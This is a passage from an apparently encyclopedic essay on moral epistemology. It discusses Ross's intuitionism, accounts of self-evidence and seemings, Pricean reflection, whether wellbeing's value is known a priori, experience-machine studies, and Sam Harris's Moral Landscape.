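- reparation for wrongs we have done;
- gratitude;
- justice, by which he meant distributing happiness according to merit;
- beneficence, or making other people's lives better;
- self-improvement;
- not harming others.

Several of Ross's prima facie duties depend on what has already happened. This was his main disagreement with Moore, who thought the right act is the one that produces the most good. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would let you produce 1,001 units for somebody else. On Moore's view, you ought to break it. Ross doubted that anyone finds this self-evident. Most of us would keep the promise unless the difference were much greater.

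The idea of a pro tanto duty removes one of Sidgwick's objections to common-sense morality. He thought that when two moral rules conflict, at least one must be wrong as it stands. But "you have a pro tanto duty to meet your friend" and "you have a pro tanto duty to help the victims" can both be true, just as two forces can pull a body in different directions at once.

Ross thought that his principles were self-evident in the way that mathematical axioms are. He meant that each is "evident without any need of proof, or of evidence beyond itself", though only to someone who is mature enough and has given it enough attention. He compared the way we come to see these principles to the way a child learns that two and two make four. She finds that two matches and two more make four matches, and that the same goes for balls on a wire. By thinking about such cases, she comes to see that it is in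 the nature of two and two to make four. Similarly, we first see that there is something right about keeping this promise and then that one, and eventually that this rightness is in the nature of keeping a promise.

If someone expects sums of even numbers to be even only because they always have been, she is using her past results as evidence. But according to Ross, we no longer need the examples once we see the principle. On his view, experience teaches us to understand the principle but is not evidence for it, so the principle can be a priori even though nobody is born knowing it.

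A child who looks at matches can go on to see why no pair of pairs could make five. It is harder to be sure that we come to see the general principle about promises in the same way. A particularist such as Dancy can accept every particular judgement Ross begins with and still deny the general principle. Ross has no further argument against that denial. He tells readers who don't see that promises create obligations that he can't prove it and can only ask them to think again.

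Ross noticed an important difference between ethics and mathematics. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, but nearly every act has some features that count for it and others that count against it. What you ought to do all things considered is therefore never self-evident. You can't deduce it from Ross's self-evident principles either, though they are a guide to what matters in the decision. Ross compared it to judging how beautiful a poem is, which nobody does by adding up its good and bad qualities.

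Ross also had less to say about Sidgwick's demand for precision. When W. A. Pickard-Cambridge raised awkward cases about promises, Ross answered that the two parties often attach unstated conditions to a promise, so a drastic change of circumstances can release the person who made it. But people can disagree about when they have tacitly agreed to a condition. Hurka finds a similar difficulty in the duty not to harm. Philosophers have argued for decades about runaway trolleys without agreeing on the difference between harming someone and failing to save him. If we can simply see that harming people is wrong, we should also be able to see what harming people is. Mathematical axioms, by contrast, are precise, and people who know them know them as precise.

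Hurka considers this a serious objection to Sidgwick as well as Ross. Sidgwick's principle of benevolence leaves open whether to aim at the greatest total good or the highest average per person. So if self-evident principles have to be precise, Sidgwick may not have any either.

### Audi's definition of self-evidence

Locke and Richard Price, an eighteenth-century intuitionist, thought that anyone who understands a self-evident claim will assent to it. That makes it hard to explain how Sidgwick could have understood Ross's principle about promises and denied that it was self-evident. Audi therefore replaced the claim that understanding compels belief with the claim that it justifies belief. On his account, a self-evident proposition is a truth that meets two conditions:

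1. If you adequately understand it, your understanding is enough to justify you in believing it.
2. If you believe it on the basis of that understanding, you know it.

The definition does not require a person to recognise quickly that the proposition is true. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. This puzzles many people until they think of a woman who carries an embryo for her daughter. Another is that if p entails q, q entails r, r entails s, and s is false, then p is false. Someone may have to work through this step by step before she adequately understands it.

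The definition also doesn't imply that everyone who understands a self-evident proposition believes it. Someone can have a justification without using it, and misleading evidence can defeat a justification she has. Someone who accepts a philosophical theory on which nothing is self-evident could still know some self-evident truths, because she doesn't need to know that they are self-evident. She could also find an argument for a self-evident truth, although she can be justified in believing it without one.

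Many obvious truths are not self-evident in this sense. McGrath's example is that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Someone who had never heard that smoking is harmful could fully understand this claim and have no reason to believe it. She would need evidence about what cigarettes do to people.

### How understanding could justify a belief

Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, accepted Audi's definition for some time before he came to think that there was something odd about it. If you ask someone why she believes that agony is bad, you don't expect her to answer "because I understand it". His argument goes like this:

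1. Whatever justifies a belief must have some suitable connection with its truth.
2. For a synthetic claim, that connection is evidence, meaning something that makes the claim more likely to be true.
3. Understanding a claim is not evidence that it is true.
4. So understanding a synthetic claim can't justify believing it.

The argument doesn't apply to analytic claims. If the meaning of "all vixens are female" makes it true, as Stratton-Lake assumes, anyone who understands it has already grasped what makes it true. But Ross's principles don't seem to be true because of their meanings.

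Audi later replied that adequate understanding connects us to whatever makes a self-evident claim true, particularly certain concepts and the relations between them. If he is right, understanding a synthetic moral truth could connect us to its truth as well as understanding an analytic one does. This is a reply to step 2, but it depends on what adequate understanding includes. If it requires only that someone can think about promises and duties, then Sidgwick had it. If it also requires her to see how promises and duties are connected, then it unsurprisingly justifies the principle, but we need to know what justifies her in thinking that she sees the connection. Chudnoff raises a similar question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If understanding takes a lot of reflection, it may itself be justified or unjustified, like a belief, and then we have to ask whether its justification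 is a priori.

Audi suggests that the concept of a moral reason contains the concept of avoiding causing pain. So anyone who has both concepts can work out, with some reflection, that there is a moral reason not to burn a person with a red-hot poker. Cowan has suggested developing Ross's view in a similar way, so that anyone who has the relevant moral concept is already implicitly committed to Ross's duties, and reflection makes the commitment explicit.

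Audi doesn't think that this containment makes the principle about pain analytic. But containment was Kant's test for analytic truth, and it is hard to see what else would be needed. If having the concept commits us to the principle, we can also ask whether we should keep using the concept, as Boghossian did about "wrong". And as Cowan stresses, what our concepts contain is partly an empirical question.

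In *Intuitionism in Ethics*, the encyclopedia entry that replaced the 2014 one, Bedke thinks that views of this kind imply conceptual mistakes in too many cases. Someone who denies that vixens are female doesn't know what a vixen is. But for any moral claim that seems true to you after careful thought, it seems possible for someone with all the relevant concepts to think about it just as carefully and reject it. She may be wrong, but she doesn't seem confused about the words. Stratton-Lake makes the same point about Sidgwick and Moore, who rejected principles like Ross's without showing any lack of understanding.

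Timothy Williamson points out that experts often deny claims that other people consider part of understanding the subject. Audi can accept this, because he never said that understanding compels belief. But it undermines one explanation of why understanding justifies belief. According to that explanation, a person who thinks about breaking promises can't help believing that it is wrong, so nobody could blame her for the belief, and she is therefore justified in holding it. If experts can understand the claim and reject it, the belief is avoidable, and she needs some other justification.

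Christopher Peacocke's explanation doesn't have this problem. If a principle is part of what defines a concept, and nothing is wrong with the concept, then beliefs that come from understanding it are bound to be true, whether or not everyone forms them. In effect, understanding justifies belief because it is reliable, a view of justification that many philosophers reject. Even if we accept that view, we need a way to tell which moral concepts have nothing wrong with them.

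### Intuitions as seemings

Stratton-Lake proposes that an intuition justifies believing a self-evident claim, and that understanding the claim only helps us have the intuition. This wouldn't work if an intuition were a firmly held belief, as Audi mostly took it to be, because a belief can't justify itself. It also wouldn't work if an intuition were only an inclination to believe. You might be inclined to believe something because it is flattering, and that inclination would be no reason to think it true.

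George Bealer gave an example that suggests intuitions are neither. It seems true that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it, as the set of red things corresponds to the property of being red. This principle is false, because there is no set of all the sets that are not members of themselves. Such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. Bealer knew this proof well and didn't believe the principle, yet it still seemed true to him when he thought about it.

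On his view, a claim can seem true much as a wall can look green. It can seem true even to someone who doesn't believe it, just as two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. In Stratton-Lake's moral example, it seems to him that if someone is permitted to do something, it is at least pro tanto wrong to try to stop her. But he doesn't believe this, because in football a striker is permitted to score and the defenders do nothing wrong by trying to prevent it.

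Williamson says he finds no special state of this kind when he introspects. Chudnoff doubts that introspection alone will settle the matter, since philosophers who rely on it disagree about what they find. Examples like Bealer's are better evidence because they show at least that something remains after the belief is gone, though it could be just an inclination to believe.

Stratton-Lake uses seemings to revise Audi's definition. On his version, a proposition is self-evident if it is true, a clear intuition of it is enough to justify believing it, and anyone who believes it on that basis knows it. He concludes that intuitionists should stop talking about self-evidence, because if the intuition provides all the justification, calling the claim self-evident adds only that the intuition is good enough for knowledge. For example, he thinks he knows that pleasure is better than agony. It also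 seems right to him to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but that intuition gives him only some justification, not knowledge.

Huemer explains why seemings justify beliefs with a general principle that he calls phenomenal conservatism:

*If it seems to you that something is true, then you have some justification for believing it, unless something defeats that justification.*

The principle covers perception and memory as well as intuition. If you seem to remember locking the car, you are justified in believing that you did, without first proving that your memory is reliable. Psychologists can explain seemings, but seemings aren't the kind of thing that can be justified, which makes them a natural place for the regress of justification to stop. The principle also implies that someone deceived by a demon about everything is justified in most of her beliefs, because things seem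 to her just as they seem to us.

But Stratton-Lake gives an example against this simple form of the principle. Suppose you barely understand some claim, and a brain implant makes it seem true to you without improving your understanding. He thinks you have no more justification for believing it than before. Phenomenal conservatism implies that you have more, at least until you find out about the implant. If he is right, it matters why a claim seems true, and he thinks it should seem true at least partly because you understand it. So intuitionists can't entirely avoid the question of how understanding is connected with moral truth.

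Moral seemings may also not be intellectual. Antti Kauppinen thinks that many of them are emotions. When you are indignant about something, it appears to you as an injustice. He argues that this explains why moral intuitions, unlike intuitions about sets, often have an emotional tone and motivate people to act. If he is right, moral intuitions can still justify beliefs, but a moral empiricist could count that justification as a posteriori. Bedke mentions that some moral intuitions may be emotional and others not. It is hard to believe that anyone *feels* that apples must be better than plums if they are better than pears and pears are better than plums. But the principle behind this inference doesn't specify which things are good, and intuitions about which things are good are the ones that could plausibly be emotional.

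### The consistent neo-Nazi

Phenomenal conservatism puts no limit on what can seem true. Williamson asks us to imagine a neo-Nazi whose views are entirely consistent, and Clayton Littlejohn has raised a similar problem. In outline, the objection is this:

1. It seems to the neo-Nazi, on reflection, that he ought to take part in genocide.
2. So he has some justification for believing that he ought to, unless something defeats it.
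3. Since all his views fit together, nothing defeats it.
4. So he is justified in believing that he ought to take part in genocide.
5. People are justified in doing what they justifiably believe they ought to do.
6. So he is justified in taking part in genocide.

This conclusion is appalling, even if it doesn't mean that he is permitted to take part. The easiest way to avoid it is to reject step 5. A person can have good reasons for a false belief about what he ought to do, but it doesn't follow that the belief justifies what he does to other people. Even without step 5, though, many people will find step 4 objectionable.

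Step 3 assumes a lot about the neo-Nazi. Almost everyone he meets will tell him he is wrong, and he needs a way to dismiss them all that doesn't conflict with anything that seems true to him. He must also never feel pity that makes his victims' suffering seem to matter. Hardly any real person could be like this, but the objection only requires that such a person be possible, because phenomenal conservatism is a principle about what justifies beliefs in every possible case.

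A phenomenal conservative might accept step 4. She already says that the demon's victim is justified in believing falsehoods, and calling a belief justified in her sense doesn't mean praising it or calling it knowledge. On her view, the neo-Nazi has reasoned well from terrible starting points. This is consistent, but it makes justification a much smaller achievement than most intuitionists hoped for. If what justifies Ross in believing that promises matter could equally justify a neo-Nazi in his beliefs, it does little to show that Ross is right.

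Others would add that a seeming justifies a belief only if seemings of that kind are usually true. This denies justification to the neo-Nazi, but also to the demon's victim. Moreover, nobody can check which moral seemings are reliable without relying on some moral beliefs. Bealer thinks intuitions are bound to be reliable when they come from understanding alone. That would also exclude the neo-Nazi, provided his intuition comes from somewhere else. But it takes us back to the problem of how our understanding of moral concepts could be rich enough to guide us.

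Chudnoff questions step 1. There may be limits on what a person can intuit, just as no one can have a visual experience of a round square. Some philosophers think an intuition is more than just a feeling that something is true. On Chudnoff's account, part of having an intuition is seeming to be aware of something that makes the claim true. It is hard to imagine what a neo-Nazi could seem to be aware of that would make genocide his duty.

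This is the most interesting reply, and it resembles Sidgwick's warning that strong feelings can be mistaken for intuitions. But the neo-Nazi would insist that he does seem to see why his victims deserve to die. If we say he only thinks he has an intuition, we must admit that a person can be wrong about whether he is having one. Then Ross could be wrong too, and he can no longer rely on intuitions just by noticing how things seem to him.

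### Grasping the nature of an act

Price gave intuition a larger role. He argued against Francis Hutcheson and Hume, who traced moral judgement to feeling. He thought it incredible that when we judge gratitude to be right, we understand nothing about gratitude and merely receive an impression. In his view, any feelings we have arise because we have already seen that gratitude is right.

John Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have revived this view under the name "Pricean reflection", most fully in *The Moral Universe* (2024). As Bedke explains it, they think we can grasp the essence of certain types of act, meaning what it is for an act to be of that type, and that some types of act have a moral character as part of their essence. Their example is protecting one's children from lethal danger. They hold that it is essential to this type of act that there is always strong moral reason to do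 it, and that we can see this by reflecting on what such protection is.

Grasping differs from seeming because a person can grasp only what is true. It may seem to a neo-Nazi that genocide is his duty, but he can't grasp that it is, because it isn't. The view also differs from Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's earlier proposal about moral fixed points, which they based on the nature of moral concepts. On this view, the truth depends on the nature of the act, so someone who disagrees could have all the right concepts and still fail to see something about the act.

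The view also begins to answer Stratton-Lake's question about how reflection could be connected with synthetic truths. If a claim is true because of how certain properties are related, and reflection lets us grasp those properties and their relation, then reflection lets us grasp what makes the claim true. But as Bedke says, many synthetic truths can't be known by thought alone, and we need to know what makes these different. Water, for example, also has an essence, but it took chemistry to discover it.

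A defender could reply that protecting a child has no hidden structure for science to discover. Once you know that someone is keeping her child from being killed, you know what she is doing. That seems right, but it makes the original claim harder to defend. An error theorist also knows what protecting a child is. She can describe it completely, recognise it whenever it happens and do it herself, yet she thinks there are no moral reasons. The only thing she seems to leave out of the nature of the act is the moral reason to do it, and whether there is such a reason is the point in dispute.

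The example is also less certain than it looks. Suppose a man's grown son is shooting people in a crowded street, the police are about to kill him, and the father could protect him by misleading them. One person may think that the father still has a strong moral reason to do this, but that the lives of the people in the street outweigh it. Another may think that in this case he has no moral reason to do it, though he will want to. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are committed to the first answer. Someone who gives the second can think just as hard about what it is to protect a child, and it isn't clear what more reflection would show her.

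### Sidgwick and Ross on promises

The accounts differ most in what they imply about someone like Sidgwick, who thought the duty to keep promises needed some justification, whereas Ross thought it as evident as anything could be. Sidgwick and Ross may disagree less than they seem to, if Sidgwick meant a duty to keep promises whatever else is at stake. But suppose both consider the same claim, that there is always some moral reason to keep a promise, and that Ross is right about it.

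If understanding a claim justifies believing it, and Sidgwick understood this one as well as Ross did, then he had as much justification for believing it but failed to use that justification. This explains well how someone can miss a truth available to him. But it leaves unclear what Sidgwick's justification was, since he reflected on the claim for years and found nothing in it that supported it. Wedgwood avoids this question by denying that the justification consists in anything in a person's mind. He thinks, as Smithies does, that everyone has justification for believing such truths simply because they are epistemically necessary. But philosophers usually explain epistemic necessity in terms of what a person could know a priori, so it can't explain why anyone can know these truths a priori.

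On phenomenal conservatism, Ross was justified in believing the claim because it seemed true to him. Sidgwick wasn't, at least not in the same way, because he didn't find it self-evident. This plausibly describes how two careful people can disagree without either being unreasonable. But the description would fit equally well if Ross were wrong, so it doesn't explain how his intuition could give him knowledge.

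The view that we grasp the natures of acts explains this. On this view, Ross knew that there is a reason to keep promises because he saw what promising is, and Sidgwick either failed to see it or failed to recognise what he saw. But grasping a truth may feel just like having a falsehood seem true, so Ross might be unable to tell which had happened to him, however carefully he reflected. Intuitionists can reply that a perfect hallucination is also indistinguishable from seeing. But we know a good deal about how eyes work and what makes them fail, and we learned much of it by checking what people see against other evidence.

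## Whether the value of wellbeing can be known a priori

Hardly anyone doubts that wellbeing is good, so this may be the easiest moral truth to defend as knowable a priori. But people may mean any of five claims by it, and some are much easier to know than others.

The safest claim about the value of wellbeing is that it is good for whoever has it. This is little more than a definition, so understanding it seems to be enough to justify believing it. The claim is therefore a priori and close to analytic.

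Moore thought the phrase "good for me" was confused. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he argued that if my pleasure is good at all, it is simply good, and everyone has a reason to promote it. Most philosophers now think that "good for" makes sense, and that a successful burglary can be good for the burglar without being good.

Stephen Darwall defines what is good for someone as what we ought to want for her insofar as we care about her. If this is right, a stranger's wellbeing is linked a priori to what I ought to want, but the link depends on my caring about the stranger. Someone who doesn't care can accept the definition and still ask why he should care.

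The main dispute is whether everyone has some reason to promote anyone's wellbeing. Many philosophers approach it by considering pain, because hardly anything is more obviously bad.

### Understanding pain and having intuitions about it

In *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, Mitchell imagines a torturer drilling into his tooth. This is bad for him because it damages the tooth and makes him afraid. It also hurts, and the pain would still be bad for him if the tooth healed overnight and he forgot his fear.

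If Audi is right, we can know just by understanding the concepts involved that there is a reason not to burn someone with a red-hot poker. Since the poker burns somebody else, this would be a reason that everyone has. But an egoist could agree that the burn would be agony and that agony is terrible for the person who feels it, yet deny that another person's agony gives him a reason to act. He uses the word "reason" just as we do when he talks about his own life, so although he seems callous, he doesn't seem to have misunderstood a word. Bedke raises this objection to views like Audi's in general.

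In *Bad by Nature*, Massin argues instead that pains are bodily episodes that are bad in some way, so that nothing could be a pain without being bad. Someone who doubts that anything is bad can accept this as a definition, but will then doubt that the drill causes pain in Massin's sense.

An intuition might do better, since it seems true on reflection that agony is bad, and few intuitions are stronger. In *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer uses an intuition like this against nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad. One argument for nihilism is that good and bad things would have to be able to motivate any rational being, and that nothing can do that. But if nihilism is true, enjoyment is never better than agony. Huemer thinks we can reasonably reverse the argument and reject one of its premises, because we are more certain that enjoyment is better than agony than we are of any premise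 about motivation.

This is a fair reply to someone who relies on an abstract theory of motivation, but it is less effective against someone who can explain the intuition away. Natural selection gives a good explanation of why everyone hates agony, and creatures that hate agony might well come to think it bad whether or not it was.

### Feeling that pain is bad

Some hedonists believe that we have something better than an intuition that pain is bad, because we can feel its badness directly. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu argues that just as you notice that your experience of a lemon's yellow is bright when you attend to it, you notice that an experience of pleasure is good when you attend to it. He calls this phenomenal introspection, and he thinks it is about as reliable as eyesight. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, who is sceptical about much of what people report from introspection,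 concedes that we can tell when we are in serious pain.

Some people believe that some pleasures are bad. Sinhababu thinks this belief has causes other than introspection. For example, someone who feels guilty about sex may condemn the pleasure it gives, although introspection alone would incline her to call it good.

Sinhababu presents our knowledge that pleasure is good as empirical rather than a priori. It comes from introspection, which counts as experience on the usual definition. He mentions that when he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something tasty and is soon convinced again. Someone who doubted that 2 + 3 = 5 would not need an experience like this to be convinced.

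Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's view is harder to classify. In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008), she argues that intrinsic goodness and badness are qualities we feel, one shared by all pleasant experiences and the other by all unpleasant ones. We get our concepts of good and bad from feeling these qualities, so it is a conceptual truth that an experience with the felt quality of badness is bad in itself. This truth seems a priori, since the experience we need to acquire a concept doesn't count as evidence. But we have to learn by introspection which experiences have that quality, such as toothache and grief, so the informative part of the theory is still empirical.

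An a priorist might still argue that memories of pain only teach us what agony is, and are not our evidence that it is bad. Suppose you learned that all your memories of pain were false. You would no longer have reason to believe that you had ever been in pain, but you could still imagine what agony is like, and it would still seem that such an experience would be bad. Sinhababu could answer that when you imagine agony, you have a faint experience of it and introspect on that experience. It is hard to say who is right, because philosophers have not settled whether attending to an imagined feeling counts as experience in the relevant sense.

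### Badness or dislike

A more serious doubt is whether introspection shows that pain is bad or only that we dislike it. *Pain for Ethicists*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, notes that doctors have published many cases of patients who say they feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. If these reports are accurate, the sensation of pain can occur without seeming bad to anyone. Many philosophers conclude that when pain is bad, it is bad because we dislike it, not because of how it feels.

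Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that pain could still be bad because of how it feels, even if some patients have the sensation without disliking it. Their pain may lack an unpleasant quality that ordinary pain has, and that quality may be why we dislike ordinary pain. *Pain's Evils* argues that unpleasantness and dislike both contribute to what makes pain bad. Introspection doesn't help much in deciding between these views, because most of us hardly ever experience unpleasantness and dislike separately.

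"This feels bad" is also ambiguous. It usually means that something is unpleasant, and an error theorist in a dentist's chair can say it sincerely. She can ask for an anaesthetic because she hates the feeling. She only denies that the feeling has the further property of being something that ought not to occur. The comparison with the lemon doesn't help against her, because brightness is just a way colours look and doesn't imply that anyone should do anything.

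Carlsmith makes a related objection to non-naturalists who use this argument. If the value of pleasure is something over and above the pleasure, then being directly acquainted with the pleasure doesn't acquaint you with its value.

Sinhababu avoids this objection because he is a naturalist. He thinks goodness is pleasure, as water is H₂O. But he admits that this isn't enough, since someone can know that there is water in a glass without being in a position to know that there is H₂O in it. So he adds a theory of moral concepts, on which something is good if hope and delight represent it accurately. These feelings are pleasant, and they are accurate if they match pleasure in what they represent, much as your sadness accurately represents a friend's feelings if she is sad too. The theory needs a full defence, which he leaves for another occasion. A mathematician may be delighted that her theorem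 is true, for example. Her delight seems to be about the theorem, and it isn't obvious why it should count as accurate only if it matches some pleasure.

### From my pain to your reasons

Even if introspection shows that my own pain is bad, I can't introspect yours. Sinhababu replies that if your experience is exactly like mine, it has the same intrinsic properties, so yours is bad if mine is. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, also begins with the evidence that severe pain gives the person who feels it, and concludes that I have as much basic reason to promote your pleasure as my own. Hewitt argues that it would be arbitrary to count the value of some experiences and ignore the value of others.

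The egoist can accept that your toothache is as bad for you as mine is for me. To refute him, we would have to show that the badness I notice in my own pain isn't merely badness for me. Introspection can hardly show this, because I have only introspected my own pains. Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that when I am in agony, the agony itself seems terrible, and the thought that it is mine adds nothing. Many people find this convincing, but it is a conclusion they reach by reflecting on pain, not something they feel along with the pain.

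Sinhababu's argument also leaves open whether everyone has a *reason* to do the better action. In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, he contrasts his view with theories that rest on norms of practical agency, which he thinks are not empirically accessible, and his theory of moral concepts doesn't connect those concepts with reasons. He does hold that states of affairs are better insofar as they contain more goodness, and that actions are better insofar as they help bring about better states of affairs, but he presents these as conceptual truths, not findings of introspection. So even if he is right, we know empirically that pleasure is good, and partly by thought alone that it makes some actions better.

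Mill had tried to reach a similar conclusion from facts about what people want. The proof in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* goes roughly like this:

1. The only proof that something is visible is that people see it. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires her own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all people taken together.
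4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and things that have become part of their happiness.
5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

Moore thought step 1 was a blunder. "Desirable" means "worth desiring", not "able to be desired", and people desire plenty of things that aren't worth having. The word is like "detestable", which means "deserving to be detested", rather than "visible", which means "able to be seen".

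On a more charitable reading, Mill was offering evidence of what is desirable, not defining the word. He had said in the same book that nobody can prove claims about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense, and he was looking for considerations that might persuade a reasonable person. Our eyes can deceive us, but what we see is still evidence of what is there. Perhaps what we desire for its own sake, after experience and reflection, is similarly evidence of what is worth desiring. This is much more plausible, and it would make our knowledge of value partly empirical, because we learn from experience what people want. But we don't observe that desire is evidence of value. Mill also doesn't offer a way to check desire comparable to the way we check sight by touch and measurement.

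Even on the charitable reading, step 3 doesn't give me a reason to promote your happiness. In an 1868 letter, Mill explained that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum must be a good too, not that every person's happiness is a good to every other person. But step 2 supports only the claim that A's happiness is a good *to A*. An egoist can accept that claim about each person and still deny having a reason to promote anyone else's happiness.

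The claim that everyone has some reason to promote anyone's wellbeing is synthetic, and no one has yet derived it from what people feel or want. If we are justified in believing it, the justification probably comes from reflection, which would make it a priori. The justification could come from an intuition like those of Sidgwick and Ross, an argument like Kant's or Gewirth's, or an inference from a description of someone's suffering. Someone who thinks reflection can't justify synthetic claims should conclude that we don't know this claim, unless she can find an observation that supports it.

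### Worlds that nobody will ever see

Wellbeing could be good without being the only thing that is good in itself. Sidgwick thought it would be irrational to aim at beauty apart from anyone's enjoyment of it. In reply, Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody ever sees. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better that the beautiful world existed than the filthy one, and that beauty was therefore good apart from its effects on anyone.

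Not everyone agrees, and Moore had changed his mind by 1912, when he suggested in *Ethics* that nothing is good in itself unless it involves some consciousness. One difficulty is that nobody can picture the beautiful world without, in a sense, looking at it, so the pleasure of imagining it may affect our judgement even though Moore told us to ignore that pleasure.

Ross's comparisons in *The Right and the Good* don't have this problem, because people live in his worlds. In one pair, the inhabitants enjoy equal pleasure, but they are all virtuous in one world and all vicious in the other. In another pair, virtue and pleasure are equal, but the inhabitants of one world understand far more about the laws of nature. In a third, the totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain are the same, but in one world the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the other way round.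 Ross thought we would all prefer the virtuous world, the knowledgeable world and the just world.

The comparisons involving virtue and knowledge count against the view that pleasure is the only good. They are weaker against the view that *wellbeing* is the only good, since Ross keeps pleasure equal but not wellbeing. A defender of this view could reply that a life of virtue or knowledge goes better for the person who lives it, even if it is no more pleasant. The comparison about justice is harder to answer this way, because the two worlds seem to contain the same total wellbeing, distributed differently. Readers who see nothing good in the misery of the vicious can compare a different pair of worlds. In one world everybody has a fairly good life, and in the other, half the people have wonderful lives and the rest have wretched ones, but total wellbeing is the same in both. If the equal world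 is better, something other than the amount of wellbeing matters.

A defender of wellbeing might reply that we are used to distributing money, which usually helps the poor more than the rich, and that we easily forget the example is about wellbeing itself. This may explain some of our preference for the equal world, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

Introspection can't establish that wellbeing is the only good either. I might notice that pleasure is good, but I can't notice that nothing else is. Sinhababu recognises this and argues separately that people disagree about morality so widely that we should give up every moral belief not formed by a reliable process. He thinks only the belief that pleasure is good, with whatever follows from it, survives. As he says, this leads us to doubt whether there are other goods, not to deny it. So even if he is right, we don't know that pleasure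 is the only good. Anyone who gives some weight to intuitions about imagined worlds also has a priori evidence that wellbeing isn't the only good.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against the claim that wellbeing consists in pleasure comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick describes a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were making friends or writing a great novel. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not merely have the experience of it. But if wellbeing consisted in pleasure, a sufficiently pleasant life in the machine would be better for us than the life we have.

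The argument needs more than the fact that people would refuse to enter the experience machine. They might think the machine would be best for them but refuse because they feel they owe something to the real world. Or they might refuse because they distrust the machine or prefer the life they are used to.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested the last possibility by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that an experience machine had produced their lives so far, and that they could stay connected or return to reality. He told some that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, some that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and some nothing about their real lives. If people care greatly about contact with reality, most of them should want to leave the machine. Many did not, and De Brigard suggested that people who reject Nozick's machine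 may be biased towards the status quo.

Dan Weijers (2014) gave students Nozick's original scenario and found that most rejected the machine, though some gave reasons the scenario was meant to rule out, such as that the machine might go wrong. He then designed a scenario to reduce such biases. A stranger learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. The students had to say whether the machine or reality would be best for him from now on, ignoring the effects on everybody else. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with less drastic ways of changing one's experience, including a pill that gives pleasant experiences and one that improves a person's general functioning.

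| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay connected; real life is in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay connected; no details of real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay connected; real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Connect to Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers | Machine is best for the stranger | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Connect to Nozick's machine | 29% |
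| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the functioning pill | 89% |

These results weaken Nozick's argument. If people rejected the machine only because they valued reality, it shouldn't matter so much whether they were already connected or whether the choice was for a stranger. But the results don't strongly support hedonism either. About 45 per cent of Weijers's students thought reality would be better for the stranger, even though he had enjoyed it much less. And De Brigard's students may have chosen to stay connected because they were attached to the people and projects they knew, rather than because they cared only about pleasure. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 13 per cent said they would enter the machine and 77 per cent said they wouldn't.

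The experiments give us evidence about why people make certain judgements, which can undercut the justification those judgements provide. But the experiments don't make the question of what wellbeing is an empirical one, because even after we allow for the biases, we are still judging what is best for the stranger in an imagined case.

Chemists discovered that water is H₂O by analysing samples that everyone agreed were water. To discover in the same way that wellbeing consists in pleasure, we would need agreed examples of lives that go well, but people disagree about whether a pleasant life in the experience machine is one. The comparison with water therefore doesn't help much, and we probably have to assess the claim about wellbeing largely by reflection. Reflection hasn't established it, and the experience machine still counts somewhat against it.

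### Housing, health and Sam Harris

Nobody can tell by reflection whether secure housing raises wellbeing. In a trial in four Canadian cities, Vicky Stergiopoulos and colleagues (2015) followed 1,198 homeless adults with mental illness for two years. Some received help with rent and a case manager, and the others received the usual services. Depending on the city, the first group spent 63 to 77 per cent of their days in stable housing, and the second spent 24 to 39 per cent. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they improved on a general questionnaire about health-related quality of life, which covers things like mobility, pain and anxiety but not whether people feel at home. What the trial shows about housing and wellbeing therefore depends partly on what we think wellbeing is.

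In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris argued that science can determine what is right and wrong as well as what raises wellbeing. He says that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad if anything is, and that any move away from it is an improvement. Since wellbeing depends on facts about brains and the world, he argues, science can show which changes are improvements. He compares wellbeing with health, which is also hard to define. Our idea of health may change as medicine advances, but he says nobody thinks medicine is unscientific because it can't prove to a sceptic that health is worth having.

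In 2013 Sam Harris invited critics to refute *The Moral Landscape* in a short essay, and the philosopher Russell Blackford chose Ryan Born's as the best. Born argued that Harris had assumed answers to the two most important moral questions, namely that wellbeing is the only thing good in itself and that we ought to maximise it. Scientists can study how to maximise wellbeing once we accept those assumptions, but the assumptions aren't scientific findings. Born also rejected Harris's comparison with health, because medical research can show how to be healthy but not that we should value health.

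Harris disagreed, replying that he uses "science" broadly, for our best attempts to understand the world, and sees no sharp boundary between science and philosophy. He also argued that every science relies on values it can't prove, such as respect for evidence and logic. He thinks some intuitions are so basic that we can't justify them by anything more basic, including the intuition that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad and that we should avoid it.

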